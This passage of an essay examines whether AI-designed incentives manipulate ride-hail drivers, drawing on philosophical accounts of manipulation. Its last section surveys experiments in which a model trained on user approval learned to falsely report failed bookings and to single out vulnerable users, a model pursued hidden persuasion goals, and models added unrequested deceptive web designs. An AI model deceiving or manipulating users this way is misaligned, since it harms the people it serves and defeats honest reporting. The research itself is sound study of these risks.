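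To find out whether somebody chose a method because it reveals reasons, one can ask what she would have done if it had not revealed any. Klenk's example is the meditation app Headspace, which sends users reminders to be mindful. If its designers would have sent the reminders anyway because they increase use of the app, the reminders are manipulative. If the designers would have dropped them, they are not. (Klenk's manuscript gives these two answers the other way round, evidently by a slip.)

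Under this test, one message can be manipulative while an identical one is not. If the note about the airport had kept the most drivers on the road, it would be manipulative on Klenk's account, even though it is true and useful, because the bandit would have chosen a useless message with the same score. He says the same of a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment only because arguments win votes. But he also says that a marketer who doesn't care about people's ends can put up a poster about the real benefits of a medicine without manipulating anyone. Both verdicts can be right only if the marketer, unlike the politician, would have rejected an equally effective poster that left the benefits out. Few marketers would do that, and people who read the poster can't know whether this one would. The indifference account is therefore better suited to judging how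 a company chooses its messages than to judging a message.

### Manipulation in plain sight

Klenk's definition does not require secrecy, so it can cover open guilt trips such as the mother's remark about Christmas. In one of his examples, Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, starts to see advertisements for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

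According to the hidden-influence account, nobody can manipulate a person who recognizes the trick. Klenk also objects that this account encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. A ride-hail company could answer complaints about its log-off message by publishing a guide to how the message works, but drivers who read it might still find it hard to stop at $190.

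### Too many manipulators

A common objection is that Klenk's definition covers too much. It would count a bakery as manipulative for timing its baking so that the smell reaches the bus stop at eight, because the bakery is not trying to show commuters their reasons for buying a roll. Klenk accepts that his definition includes many ordinary sales and much of what parents do with young children, but he replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. In 2024 he still said that a key challenge was the risk of classifying too many AI systems as manipulative.

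The reply is consistent, but it makes "manipulative" a weak criticism of the log-off message. To criticize the message but not the bakery, one needs to know when people are entitled to be influenced in a way that reveals reasons. Klenk suggests that this depends on context, as when parents owe their children more explanation as the children grow up. One could similarly argue that a company owes reasons to someone deciding whether she is too tired to drive. That argument seems right, but it depends on the danger of driving tired, which is not part of the definition.

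In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) distinguishes whether someone has been manipulated from whether anyone manipulated them. On this view, a person's behavior is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. If Iago turned out to be an android, Othello's belief about Desdemona would be just as manipulated, regardless of whether the android had intentions. The driver could have a complaint even if nobody had manipulated her. But she would have to say what the injustice was, which is harder for her than for Othello because the company told her the truth.

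### Four axes

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, do not settle on one definition. They describe four axes along which possible definitions differ:

- **Incentives:** whether influencing people in this way increases the reward the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** whether the system behaves as though it reasons or plans about how the behavior will serve some objective.
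- **Covertness:** how far people are unaware of the way the system is trying to change their behavior, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm:** whether the influence leaves people worse off.

Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to describe how a system functions and make no claim about whether it has a mind. They want to distinguish a system that influences people by chance from one that does so systematically to reach a goal, and they discuss several ways to make this distinction precise. Under Henry Ashton's definition, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Kenton and colleagues propose identifying agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects.

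The bandit meets much of this standard for intent. It has alternatives, and it would switch messages if drivers began to ignore the round number. In a thin sense it even foresees the result, because it stores the share of drivers who are likely to continue. But it has no information about why they continue. The language model's plan includes the reason, which is that a driver near a target is reluctant to stop. Because the plan relies on this effect on the driver, the case for intent is much stronger.

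The two systems are nearly opposite on the first two axes, incentive and intent. The bandit has a clear incentive, since it is rewarded for extra trips, but it has no plan. The language model has a plan, but it has never been rewarded for an extra trip unless the company trained it on trip data. It may have learned the tactic from human writing, which is one of the routes to manipulation that Carroll and colleagues describe. A definition that required both incentive and intent could therefore miss both systems.

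The sentence in the plan is good evidence of intent but not proof, because a model can write down a reason that had little to do with its choice. One test is to tell the model that drivers in this city ignore targets and see whether it drops the message. Even if it does, that would not show that the model considers the drivers' reluctance a fault. It would have intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense but not in that of Noggle's trickery account, on which a manipulator tries to move people away from what the manipulator considers ideal.

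The plan also bears on the indifference account. Klenk doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons, since most could not grasp causes. That doubt is out of date for language models, which can readily list what a tired driver would want to know before taking another trip, such as the likely fare and the drive home. The model in the example made no such list, but a model that chose its message from one, and rejected effective messages that told her nothing useful, would arguably not be indifferent.

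Carroll and colleagues see problems with both including intent in a definition of manipulation and leaving it out. Nobody agrees on how to measure intent, but without it a system could count as manipulative for something it did once while exploring at random. They are more confident about covertness, which they consider a likely prerequisite. If a person knows about the influence and assents to it, they call it persuasion, and if she knows and does not assent, they call it coercion. This distinction doesn't fit the driver who understands the message, resents it and keeps driving. She wasn't coerced, since she could have gone offline with one tap, and Klenk's account handles her case better.

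Whether the message harmed the driver depends on what it is compared with. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it. The driver might have been better off with no message, but no better off with the note about the airport, which could also have kept her out late. The company can make its message look harmless by choosing which alternative to compare it with.

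### Who answers for the message

Views about who manipulates the driver don't map neatly onto views about who is responsible.

| View | What manipulates her | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| No intent needed (Pepp and colleagues) | The bandit or the language model | The company, for releasing it without enough precautions |
| Intent required | Nothing in the bandit case; the language model only if its plan counts as intent | The company may be negligent, but it is not a manipulator |
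| Looser sense (Nyholm) | A team of people and software | The people in the team |
| Indifference (Klenk) | Any system or person whose choice of method ignores her reasons | Depends on a separate judgment of whether the influence was wrong |
| Careless deployment | The software, because its designers or users took too little care | Those designers or users |

Pepp and colleagues are the most willing to call an algorithm a manipulator, but they still hold companies responsible for what it does. Carroll and colleagues also say that attributing intent to a system does not excuse its designers. A company can't fine a bandit algorithm or make it apologize, so responsibility must fall on a person or organization if it is to change anything.

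The manager who approved the message without reading it wanted more evening trips, so she had the aim that Baron requires. Whether she was reckless depends on what she knew. If drivers had complained about earlier log-off messages and she stopped reading the designs anyway, she knowingly took a risk, and on Baron's view she may well be a manipulator. If it never occurred to her that a model might write such a message, she was at most negligent, because she failed to notice a risk she should have noticed. If manipulation required her to intend the effect, we would judge her more leniently than a colleague who read the plan and approved it, and both of them would have a reason not to read the plans they approve.

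She may also have had little choice. If the company gives her an hour to approve 41 designs, she has less than 90 seconds for each, and her signature mainly gives the company someone to blame. The company chose the objective, the number of designs and the deadline. The developer of the language model is further removed from the decision because it may know nothing about these drivers, though it could foresee that customers would ask its model for ways to keep people working.

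A company has less excuse for overlooking the language model's tactic than for overlooking the bandit's. The model's plan explained in a sentence how the message was supposed to work, so anyone who read it could have objected. A manager who opens the bandit's records finds only that the round number scored 31 percent and the alternative 26 percent. To learn why the round number did better, she would have to read the messages and think about how they affect a tired driver.

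## Whether paying people can manipulate them

A ride-hail company that offers a driver $60 for 20 evening trips can reasonably deny that the offer is manipulative. Manipulators get people to act without giving them good reasons, but the company gives the driver money she can spend on rent, which is a reason to work. *Strings Attached*, a Times Higher Education review of a book by the political theorist Ruth Grant, describes the common view that an incentive is a voluntary trade that benefits both sides and that anyone can refuse.

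Some philosophical accounts of manipulation support this defense. On Raz's view, manipulation doesn't change a person's options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Claudia Mills distinguished changing the external features of someone's choice from changing internal ones, such as her beliefs and desires, and used "manipulation" only for morally troubling cases of changing internal ones. *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer, 2024) quotes the philosopher Sophie Gibert, who describes wrongful manipulation as influencing a person's practical reasoning "though not by providing additional reasons." A bonus changes what a trip pays, so it provides an additional reason. On these views, offering the driver $60 doesn't manipulate her, though she can complain that it is too little.

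### What the money does not explain

This is a good defense of the payment. But an incentive design also includes how the offer is presented, a rule for who gets which offer, and often a threshold, and the company has to defend each of these separately.

The threshold in design B is part of the payment, because the twentieth trip pays an extra $60 and the threshold therefore changes the driver's options. The advance credit in design C doesn't change what she is paid. If she works more under C than under B, the amount of money can't be the reason. The company also can't cite the $60 to justify the progress bar, since it could pay the $60 without one.

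Targeting is harder to classify. Design D changes the driver's options, because she gets a target of 20 trips when a colleague gets 30. But the company chose her target by studying when she tends to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the line between changing someone's options and influencing her psychology may be unclear even in ordinary cases. Someone who threatens to end a friendship changes his friend's options, yet he seems to interfere with the friend's decision at least as directly as Iago interfered with Othello's by leaving a handkerchief for him to find. Anne Barnhill also holds that someone can manipulate a person by changing her options or situation and thereby her attitudes. The company therefore can't show that D isn't manipulative just by pointing out that the target is a term of payment.

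### Four designs, seven accounts

The table applies the philosophers' definitions to these four designs, which they did not discuss. It assumes that the company wants more evening trips and would use whichever design produced the most.

| Account | A: $3 a trip | B: $60 at 20 trips, with a bar | C: $60 in advance | D: a target fitted to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No: she sees all of it | Probably not: she can guess what the bar is for | Partly: she may not notice the credit's effect on her | Yes: she can't tell that a model fitted the target |
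| Trickery | No: no faulty belief or feeling | Only if the company thinks the bar's pull is unwarranted | Yes, if it wants her to feel a loss it thinks unwarranted | Possibly: she may assume that everyone has this target |
| Pressure | No: refusing costs her only the bonus | Slightly: unfinished goals are uncomfortable | Yes, mildly: stopping means losing the credit | More than B: the discomfort comes when she would usually stop |
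| Mistake | No: she works for the pay | Only if the bar overrides her judgment | Depends on whether loss aversion is a mistake | Depends on whether she is wrong to go past her usual limit |
| Interference with reasons | No: it adds a reason | Only if the bar is meant to distract her from her reasons | Yes, if the credit is meant to make her overrate $60 | Only if the target is meant to make her choose badly |
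| Indifference | Yes: the company would have used anything that worked | Yes: same reason | Yes: same reason | Yes: same reason |
| Cluster | Hardly at all | Slightly: it plays on a dislike of unfinished goals | More: it exploits loss aversion, though openly | Most: hidden, personal and unexpected |

A counts as manipulation only under the indifference account, and only because of how the company chose the offer. The same $3 offer, in the same wording, would not count as manipulation if the company had chosen it because a flat rate is easy for drivers to evaluate.

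C and D fail for different reasons. Telling drivers that a model had set their targets would answer the main complaint about D under the hidden-influence account. The same openness would do less for C, because a driver can know exactly how an advance credit works and still hate to lose it. Whether that feeling leads her into a mistake depends on what is good for her.

### Whether a target is a mistake

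Farber argues that a daily income target is an inefficient way to earn money. The driver with a $240 target took 20 hours to earn $480 over a good day and a bad one. She could have earned the same amount and had two more hours of free time by working 12 hours on the good day and 6 on the bad one.

But Farber's formal model treats the target as part of what the driver wants. In that model, she wastes two hours of her time but makes no mistake by her own preferences. Economists can use her loss aversion to predict when she will stop working, without deciding whether it should also count in judging what is good for her.

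One reason to respect such preferences is that someone who hates to come home short will feel bad if she does, even if an economist calls this irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sarah Skwire's related worry that critics may say people were manipulated because they can't believe anyone would freely choose as those people did. Critics who say a driver was manipulated can then be dismissing her judgment.

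Respecting loss aversion does not make C harmless, however. Suppose a driver needs two more trips to keep the $60, has come to think of the money as hers, and has a λ of 2. Losing it would cause her disappointment worth another $60. After counting the fares, she puts the tiredness and lost time from the two trips at $80. Compared with having no offer at all, her choices are worth:

| Design | If she goes home | If she makes the two trips |
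|---|---|---|
| B | $0 | $60 − $80 = −$20 |
| C | −$60, from disappointment | $60 − $80 = −$20 |

She goes home under B but drives under C. If her disappointment is a mistake, C has led her to put up with $80 of tiredness for $60. If it is a preference, she was right to drive, since losing $20 is better than losing $60, but she is still $20 worse off than under B.

The same is true of every driver in this example who makes the trips under C but not under B. Drivers for whom the trips cost less than $60 would make them under either design, and those for whom they cost more than $120 would make them under neither. The presentation changes behavior only between those figures, where the trips cost the driver more than they pay. At the lower average estimate of λ, 1.31, the range runs only from $60 to about $79, though drivers within it still lose out. This narrower range may be one reason field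 experiments have found so little extra work from loss-framed pay.

The best defense of C is that $80, which is what the two trips seem to cost the driver at ten on a Friday night, may be too high. On Monday, when she was rested, she may have put the cost at $40 and planned to make the trips. If Monday's figure is right, going home is a mistake, and C makes her $20 better off by helping her stick to her plan. A daily income target can work the same way for a driver who doesn't trust herself late in a shift.

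This defense is plausible for some drivers, but the taxi data give it little support. Farber found that drivers respond more to pay as they gain experience. If targets were a valuable discipline, we might expect experienced drivers to keep them, though perhaps they no longer need them. The driver's judgment on Monday is also not always better than her judgment on Friday, because on Monday she can't know how tired she will be by then, and the danger of driving while exhausted is a good reason to change a plan.

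Self-control is a weaker defense of D. A driver who sets her own target bases it on her plan, but the company chose 20 trips because she usually stops at 18. If she stops there because she gives up too easily, D may help her. But if she can't safely drive more than 18, the company has set the target just past a sensible limit. The size of the bonus also matters, since $60 may be worth two more tiring trips, while a $6 bonus relies on her wish to reach the target.

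A driver may have good reasons for working to a target she sets herself, but they don't justify a company giving her a target of its own.

### Playing at work

Points, badges and progress bars are harder to defend than money. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection, Moti Gorin accepts that incentives create reasons, but argues that gamification, which adds features of games to activities that aren't games, is always manipulative. He says it gives people "game reasons," which come from made-up goals and rules. A driver has ordinary reasons to take or refuse another trip, such as the fare and how tired she is. If she takes it to fill a progress bar, she is acting for a game reason instead.

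Gorin doesn't think this is always wrong. He sees nothing wrong with a parent making a game of a young child's meals, because small children don't yet respond to reasons as adults do. With adults, he thinks there is always a reason against it, but other considerations can outweigh that reason, as when a game helps a vulnerable patient take her pills on time.

His definition may cover too much, since the company also made up the rule that 20 trips earn $60. In the same collection, Parmer mentions an enthusiast whose examples of gamification include the 12,000 francs that Napoleon offered in 1795 for a better way to preserve food. Parmer considers this far too broad, which seems right, because an inventor could want the money without caring about the contest. Gorin's argument is therefore stronger against the bar than against the bonus, and it applies only to drivers whom the bar influences.

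Kim and Werbach (2016), in *More than Just a Game*, judge gamified work case by case rather than rejecting it in general. They ask whether a scheme takes unfair advantage of workers, undermines their autonomy, causes harm or damages their character. One of their examples is LiveOps, a company whose 20,000 independent agents answered customer calls from home. It gave them points and badges instead of money for completing training modules, and additional points for their performance on calls. A company that does this may keep all the profit from the extra work. Design B does pay drivers, which partly answers the charge of exploitation but not the charge of manipulation.

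A scheme can also be dangerous without manipulating anyone. Kim and Werbach describe the San Francisco Bay Bridge, where the toll falls at a set time. Some motorists who arrive shortly before that time pull off the road or stop in a traffic lane to wait. The toll is public, and everyone understands it. Design B could cause similar problems, because a driver who needs one more trip before the offer expires has a $60 incentive to hurry. Kim and Werbach hold that designers share responsibility for harm they could reasonably have foreseen.

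They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the designer has probably gone too far if a player would conclude on reflection that she should have spent the time differently. This rule works well for the message about $200, since the company could ask drivers the next day whether they were glad they stayed out. It is less reliable for bonuses, because a driver may regret working an evening even if it was a good bet when she decided to.

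### What makes manipulation wrong

If C manipulates the driver, the $20 loss is an obvious objection to it, but harm can't fully explain what is wrong with it. If Monday's figure was right, C made her $20 better off, and she might still resent the company for playing on her dislike of losses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who argue about whether governments may nudge citizens toward healthier choices don't settle the matter by showing that the nudges work.

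Many philosophers say instead that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's ability to govern her own life. Sarah Buss doubts this, because manipulation usually leaves the choice with its target and even depends on her making it. The log-off message, for example, depends on the driver tapping a button. Buss also denies that an autonomous person would always object to being manipulated, since courtship involves a good deal of manipulation that people enjoy.

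A defender of autonomy can reply that a person may still be able to choose but be less able to get what she wants. A driver who wanted to be asleep by midnight has lost some control over her evening, even though she tapped the button herself. Courtship is also a poor model for paid work, because a person may want a lover to be a little mysterious, but it is hard to see why she would want this from the company that calculates her pay. Patricia Greenspan's suggestion that wrongful manipulation breaks the terms of a relationship fits this difference well.

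*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) adds the more practical argument that people should be left to decide for themselves because they usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do. For example, a driver's company may know to the minute when she tends to stop driving, but not that her daughter is ill.

Another explanation is that manipulators treat people as devices. Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal ..." But companies also treat pay as a lever when they calculate how many more hours drivers will work for 10 percent more money, so by this explanation A would be as objectionable as C. Massimo Renzo avoids this problem by arguing that a manipulator turns a person's ability to respond to reasons against itself, to serve the manipulator's own ends. A company that offers A uses the driver's ability to weigh money against tiredness,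 but doesn't try to make her weigh them badly.

Gibert thinks all these explanations are mistaken, and that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right against interference. Parmer describes one of Gibert's examples, in which a saleswoman shows a customer expensive suits first so that the ties will seem cheap. The saleswoman makes his reasoning worse, but Gibert thinks she does him no wrong. If Gibert is right, C may be no worse than a clever shop display unless it infringes a right. It might infringe a right not to be misled if the app shows the $60 as part of the driver's balance without making clear that she could lose it. D might infringe a right to limit how the company uses her records.

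Parmer replies that Gibert has no general theory of these rights, so she can pick a suitable one whenever a case looks wrong. This is a serious objection to Gibert's view as a theory, but it matters less for a driver, who can often name a specific right and doesn't need to know whether it explains every other case. Parmer thinks manipulation is wrong by default. Where it seems acceptable, as in sport or bargaining, he suggests this may be because people have accepted the conventions of a contest. On this view, it matters whether the driver has joined a contest at all. She may expect a company to bargain hard over pay, but she probably doesn't expect it to study when her willpower runs out.

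### Incentives as power

Grant sees an incentive as a use of power, not merely a trade. In an interview with the CFA Institute, she describes coercion, bargaining and persuasion as three ways of using power, and treats incentives as a kind of bargaining. None of the three is always right or wrong. A Cato Institute review of her book gives the examples of a homeowner who justifiably drives out an intruder at gunpoint and a young man who charms a rich widow out of her money. Bribery is an especially clear case of a wrongful bargain, since both sides agree to the deal and both are guilty.

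The review lists three conditions that Grant thinks any use of power must meet: it must have a legitimate purpose, leave the response voluntary and not damage character. Getting more evening trips is a legitimate purpose. To illustrate damage to character, Kim and Werbach imagine two men who save a drowning child for points. The men do the right thing but show an indifference to the child's life that could become a habit. A driver might similarly see her passengers as steps toward a bonus, but most people drive for money anyway, so any damage to her character is probably slight.

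Whether workers take part voluntarily is a more serious problem. A driver can ignore a bonus, but if the bar and the messages come with the app, she may be able to avoid them only by quitting. Kim and Werbach think it unreasonable to expect workers to quit over such a feature, and doubt that formal consent means much when quitting is the only alternative. They also note that although poker players agree to be deceived for fun, it is unclear whether workers can make the same agreement with an employer. A clause in the terms of service hardly settles whether they can.

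A driver's acceptance shows less the more she depends on the income. Suppose she owes rent tomorrow and makes two more trips for a few dollars. She need not be confused or weak-willed, since needing rent is a good reason to work, so the offer would not count as manipulation on most accounts. It might still exploit her. Kim and Werbach describe a ship's master in danger who agreed to pay £1,000 because the only ship nearby would not help for less. He agreed voluntarily, but the other master took unfair advantage of the lack of competition.

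On Klenk's view, behavior is manipulated when an injustice explains it, so some of these cases would count as manipulation after all. If the company had unfairly cut the driver's pay and then offered her a small bonus she could no longer afford to refuse, the injustice would help explain why she accepted. But the complaint would be about the pay cut, and rewording the bonus offer wouldn't address it.

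### A driver who asks for it

Some people want software to push them to change their habits. Parmer's chapter opens with Habitica, an app in which users create a character and list the habits they want to gain or lose. Flossing three times a week might earn the character gold, and eating too much junk food might damage its health. Nobody has to use the app, and users choose the habits themselves.

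Suppose a driver sets herself a target of $200 a day and asks the app to remind her if she tries to log off within $10 of it. She then gets the same message that seemed manipulative before, but she knows why it has appeared, and it helps her follow her own plan. The company may benefit from the extra trip, but it sends the message because she asked for it.

The driver also asked for the reminder, unlike the woman whose brother used guilt to keep her from returning to an abusive partner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that such manipulation may be justified, but that it would be better to find another way. Renzo would add that the brother still imposes a goal on his sister, even though she shares it. The driver's request makes this objection much weaker against the app.

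But the request covers only the $200 target she chose, not a $210 target that a model predicts will lead to another trip. She must also be able to withdraw it easily, since a setting she chose last month should not make it harder to stop when she has a migraine. If the purpose is really self-control, the app should also offer to remind her to stop after ten hours. A company that offers only the reminder to keep driving is helping her with self-control only where it profits. It would be worse still if the company used her request to fit targets under design D, because it would be using a weakness she revealed while trying to protect herself.

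## Experiments with AI systems that influence people

A company can exploit a driver's weakness only if a person or software finds it first. An AI model that designs incentives might find a weakness in its data or have learned about it from its training text, and it might exploit that weakness without being told to. Researchers have tested both possibilities, but mostly in games, simulations and chat conversations rather than in workplaces.

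### Steering people by timing their rewards

An early demonstration involved no language model and no psychology textbook. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a system that learned to steer people in simple games. They did it in three steps:

1. They trained a neural network, which they called the learner model, on records of people playing a game in the ordinary way. It learned to predict a player's next choice from her earlier choices and rewards.
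2. They trained a second system, the adversary, to control the learner model by trial and error. This took hundreds of thousands of training steps, far more than they could have run with real people.
3. They let the adversary play against people recruited online. The learner model followed each person's choices and estimated what she would do next.

In one game, the player chose between a left and a right square 100 times. Each choice produced either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each turn, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to put exactly 25 rewards on each square over the whole game, so neither square offered more. Yet the 157 participants chose the square the adversary was steering them toward 70 percent of the time.

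In simulated games, the adversary typically began with a run of rewards on the target square. Once the player had settled on that square, the adversary placed rewards on the other one, where she was unlikely to find them. If she switched squares, it briefly increased the rewards on the target square. Some simulated players tried the other square, got nothing and went straight back, so the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

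These tactics were partly specific to people. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm, it got simulated human players to choose the target 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the adversary trained on human data.

In another game, participants had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the order of the symbols and received no information about how each participant was doing. Participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

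The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, the participant received 20 units of money and could send some to a partner. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible in the partner's role returned generous amounts at first, cut its repayments once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. Another adversary, trained the same way but to equalize the two players' earnings, left a smaller gap between them.

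The game with the squares is the closest of the three to incentive design, because the adversary had a fixed budget and chose only when to spend it. A ride-hail company could similarly offer a driver as many daytime bonuses as evening ones over a month, but make the daytime offers when her records suggest she will be asleep. A regulator who only counted the offers would miss the problem.

The stakes were very low, however. Participants received 40 cents plus their winnings, so they had little reason to think hard. The steering also cost them little, since anyone who chose the same square every time would have earned 25 cents, whichever square it was. By contrast, a driver may lose sleep if a company steers them into working into the evening.

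The game came from a contest that Dan and Loewenstein launched in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019) to test whether mathematical models of choice or psychological rules of thumb are better at biasing people's choices. The mathematical models won, according to *Towards Choice Engineering* (2025), a conference abstract.

In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues later studied how such reward schedules work in the first two kinds of game. People's behavior before any steering predicted how susceptible they would be, with a correlation of 0.6 in absolute value. Thirty-six percent of people resisted the steering. The researchers propose using such measurements to detect covert steering, but a company could also use them to decide whom to steer.

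### Training on approval

Dezfouli and colleagues built their adversary to steer people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a chatbot trained only to please its users would learn to manipulate them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model that is small by current standards, and had other language models play its users. After each batch of conversations, they trained it toward replies that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down.

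Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to tell the user that the booking had gone through, or to raise doubts about whether the user wanted to go. In another, users discussed problems such as the temptation to take drugs, and the model learned to encourage them to give in.

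Real users would probably not all reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with only 2 percent of users doing so. They gave those users background details suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users but still gave everyone else sensible advice. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a more than one-in-three chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

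Design D raises a similar problem. If a model sets harsh targets only for the few drivers who can't resist them, the average driver's experience will look fine.

Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75 percent of the data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Similarly, if a company banned the message about $200, its software might switch to a countdown.

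Williams and colleagues also had the trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. This reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, although they had not trained the model on written reasoning. If a model designs a target for drivers, an explanation in its plan that the target is good for them is therefore only weak evidence that it is.

The experiments were all simulated, and the researchers decided which users would reward which behavior. They admit that one of their settings is unrealistic, but argue that the results matter if even a small minority of real people give feedback this way, which seems plausible. The experiments show that a model trained on approval can learn to single out vulnerable people, but they can't show how often this happens in commercial products.

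El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used a similar process to train two small models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Nine of ten measures of harmful content rose, by widely varying amounts. In the best-known result, disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled, from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of posts. In Llama's posts it fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose by a reported 14 percent, from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches.

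They then showed people pairs of product descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent, so what the model had learned from simulated customers carried over to real people, at least in their stated preferences. Too few of the descriptions contained misrepresentation to explain much of this preference. Most of the improvement probably came from better writing.

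### Ten thousand participants

In a Google DeepMind experiment, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, which is closest to the trickery account.

Each participant marked her position on a question on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about it, and marked her position again. Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned her to one of three conditions:

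- **Baseline:** she turned over cards with arguments written in advance, and did not talk to a model.
- **Non-explicit steering:** she exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model. It had a hidden goal of moving her toward one side, but its instructions did not mention manipulative tactics and told it not to deceive her or invent misinformation.
- **Explicit steering:** she had the same kind of conversation, but the model's instructions told it to use particular manipulative tactics.

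The cards also favored one side, so the baseline shows what slanted information does without a conversation.

Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened if the participant already leaned the model's way, or had no leaning, and moved further, for example from 60 to 90. They counted it as flipped if she started on the other side and crossed the midpoint. After that, they asked her to act on her view:

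| Domain | Position | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a national policy | Signing a petition | Donating part of her bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaigning nonprofit |
| Finance | How to divide $1,000 of imaginary money between a steady and a risky fund | Seeing a financial adviser | Investing an extra $1 bonus in the same way |
| Health | Which of two food supplements she preferred | Seeing a health adviser | Giving up part of her bonus for a trial of the supplement |

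Participants learned only at the end that the nonprofits, funds and supplements did not exist, so they made their choices believing they were giving up or risking real money. Those choices are a better measure than asking people what they would do, though a dollar is still a much smaller stake than a night's work.

The results differed by domain. The next table shows where the model had a statistically significant advantage or disadvantage compared with the cards.

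| Domain | Strengthened belief | Flipped belief | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Higher under both kinds of steering | Higher under both | Higher under both | No clear difference |
| Finance | Higher under both, and highest under explicit steering | Higher under both | No clear difference | Higher under both |
| Health | Lower under non-explicit steering | Higher under explicit steering | No clear difference | No clear difference |

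The model got people to commit more money only in finance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking with the model may simply have helped participants understand the technical details of the funds. In health, the cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users, and participants found the model repetitive.

Participants in India also responded differently from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. A company that tested a design on drivers in Boston would therefore learn little about how it affects drivers in Mumbai.

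Akbulut and colleagues had another model check the model's replies for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. They did this only for public policy, where they had compared the checking model's judgments with people's. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 percent of replies under explicit steering and 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering.

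The second figure is the better guide to what a model does when nobody asks it to manipulate, although the model was still instructed to win people over without revealing its goal. Some of the tactics may also not have been manipulative. On Noggle's trickery account, frightening someone about a policy that is in fact dangerous isn't manipulation.

Under explicit steering, the model used these tactics more than three times as often, but it was no better at changing beliefs or behavior in public policy. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged other groups or made participants doubt their surroundings. No tactic was significantly associated with what participants did afterwards. The results for individual tactics are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt mainly on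 people who were already resisting.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that researchers must measure how often a system uses manipulative tactics separately from how well those tactics work. An auditor who only counted tactics would give a bad mark to a clumsy system whose guilt trips annoy everyone and a good one to a system that sends a single manipulative message that works. Measuring only behavior would lead her to treat good arguments as manipulation whenever they changed someone's mind. Among the bonuses, design A could produce more evening trips than design D without any manipulative tactic.

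### Web pages with tricks nobody requested

A model can influence drivers without talking to them, by writing an offer, a screen or a payment rule that a company then shows to thousands of people. Studies of websites made by models match this case more closely than studies of models talking to people, because they examine what a model designs for others to use.

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) asked 20 people to build pages for an imaginary shoe company with ChatGPT. Each participant first requested a basic page, then asked for changes that would increase sales or newsletter sign-ups, in neutral language such as "we need to get more people to buy our product." All 20 participants ended up with deceptive designs, on average five per page and at most nine. These included countdown timers, limited-time offers and reviews from invented customers. ChatGPT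 gave only one disclaimer and never warned anyone that the designs were deceptive. Most participants were satisfied, and only four raised concerns.

The participants had asked for more sales, so the business goal could still have been the cause. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deception at Scale* by having four models generate 1,080 parts of shopping websites, such as carts and sign-up forms. Some prompts mentioned no one's interests, some listed business goals such as maximizing revenue, and some listed usability principles. Designers checked every part by hand and found at least one deceptive design in 52.5 percent of the parts when the prompt mentioned no interests, 68.3 percent when it listed business goals, and 46.7 percent when it listed usability principles.

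A company that asks a model for a bonus scheme will almost certainly mention a business goal, so the middle figure is the most relevant. But Chen and colleagues defined deceptive designs broadly. The largest group was colors chosen to prompt action, such as a red button meant to create urgency. Another large group was missing information, such as a sign-up form without a privacy policy, which could be an oversight. The researchers also didn't ask human designers to build the same parts, so the study can't show that the models were worse than people.

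Other examples are harder to excuse, such as sign-in windows that users couldn't close. Membership cancellation screens warned customers about everything they would lose, and one said their current price might not be available if they came back. Nobody had requested this loss framing. A model that adds loss framing to a cancellation screen might well add it to a screen where a driver logs off.

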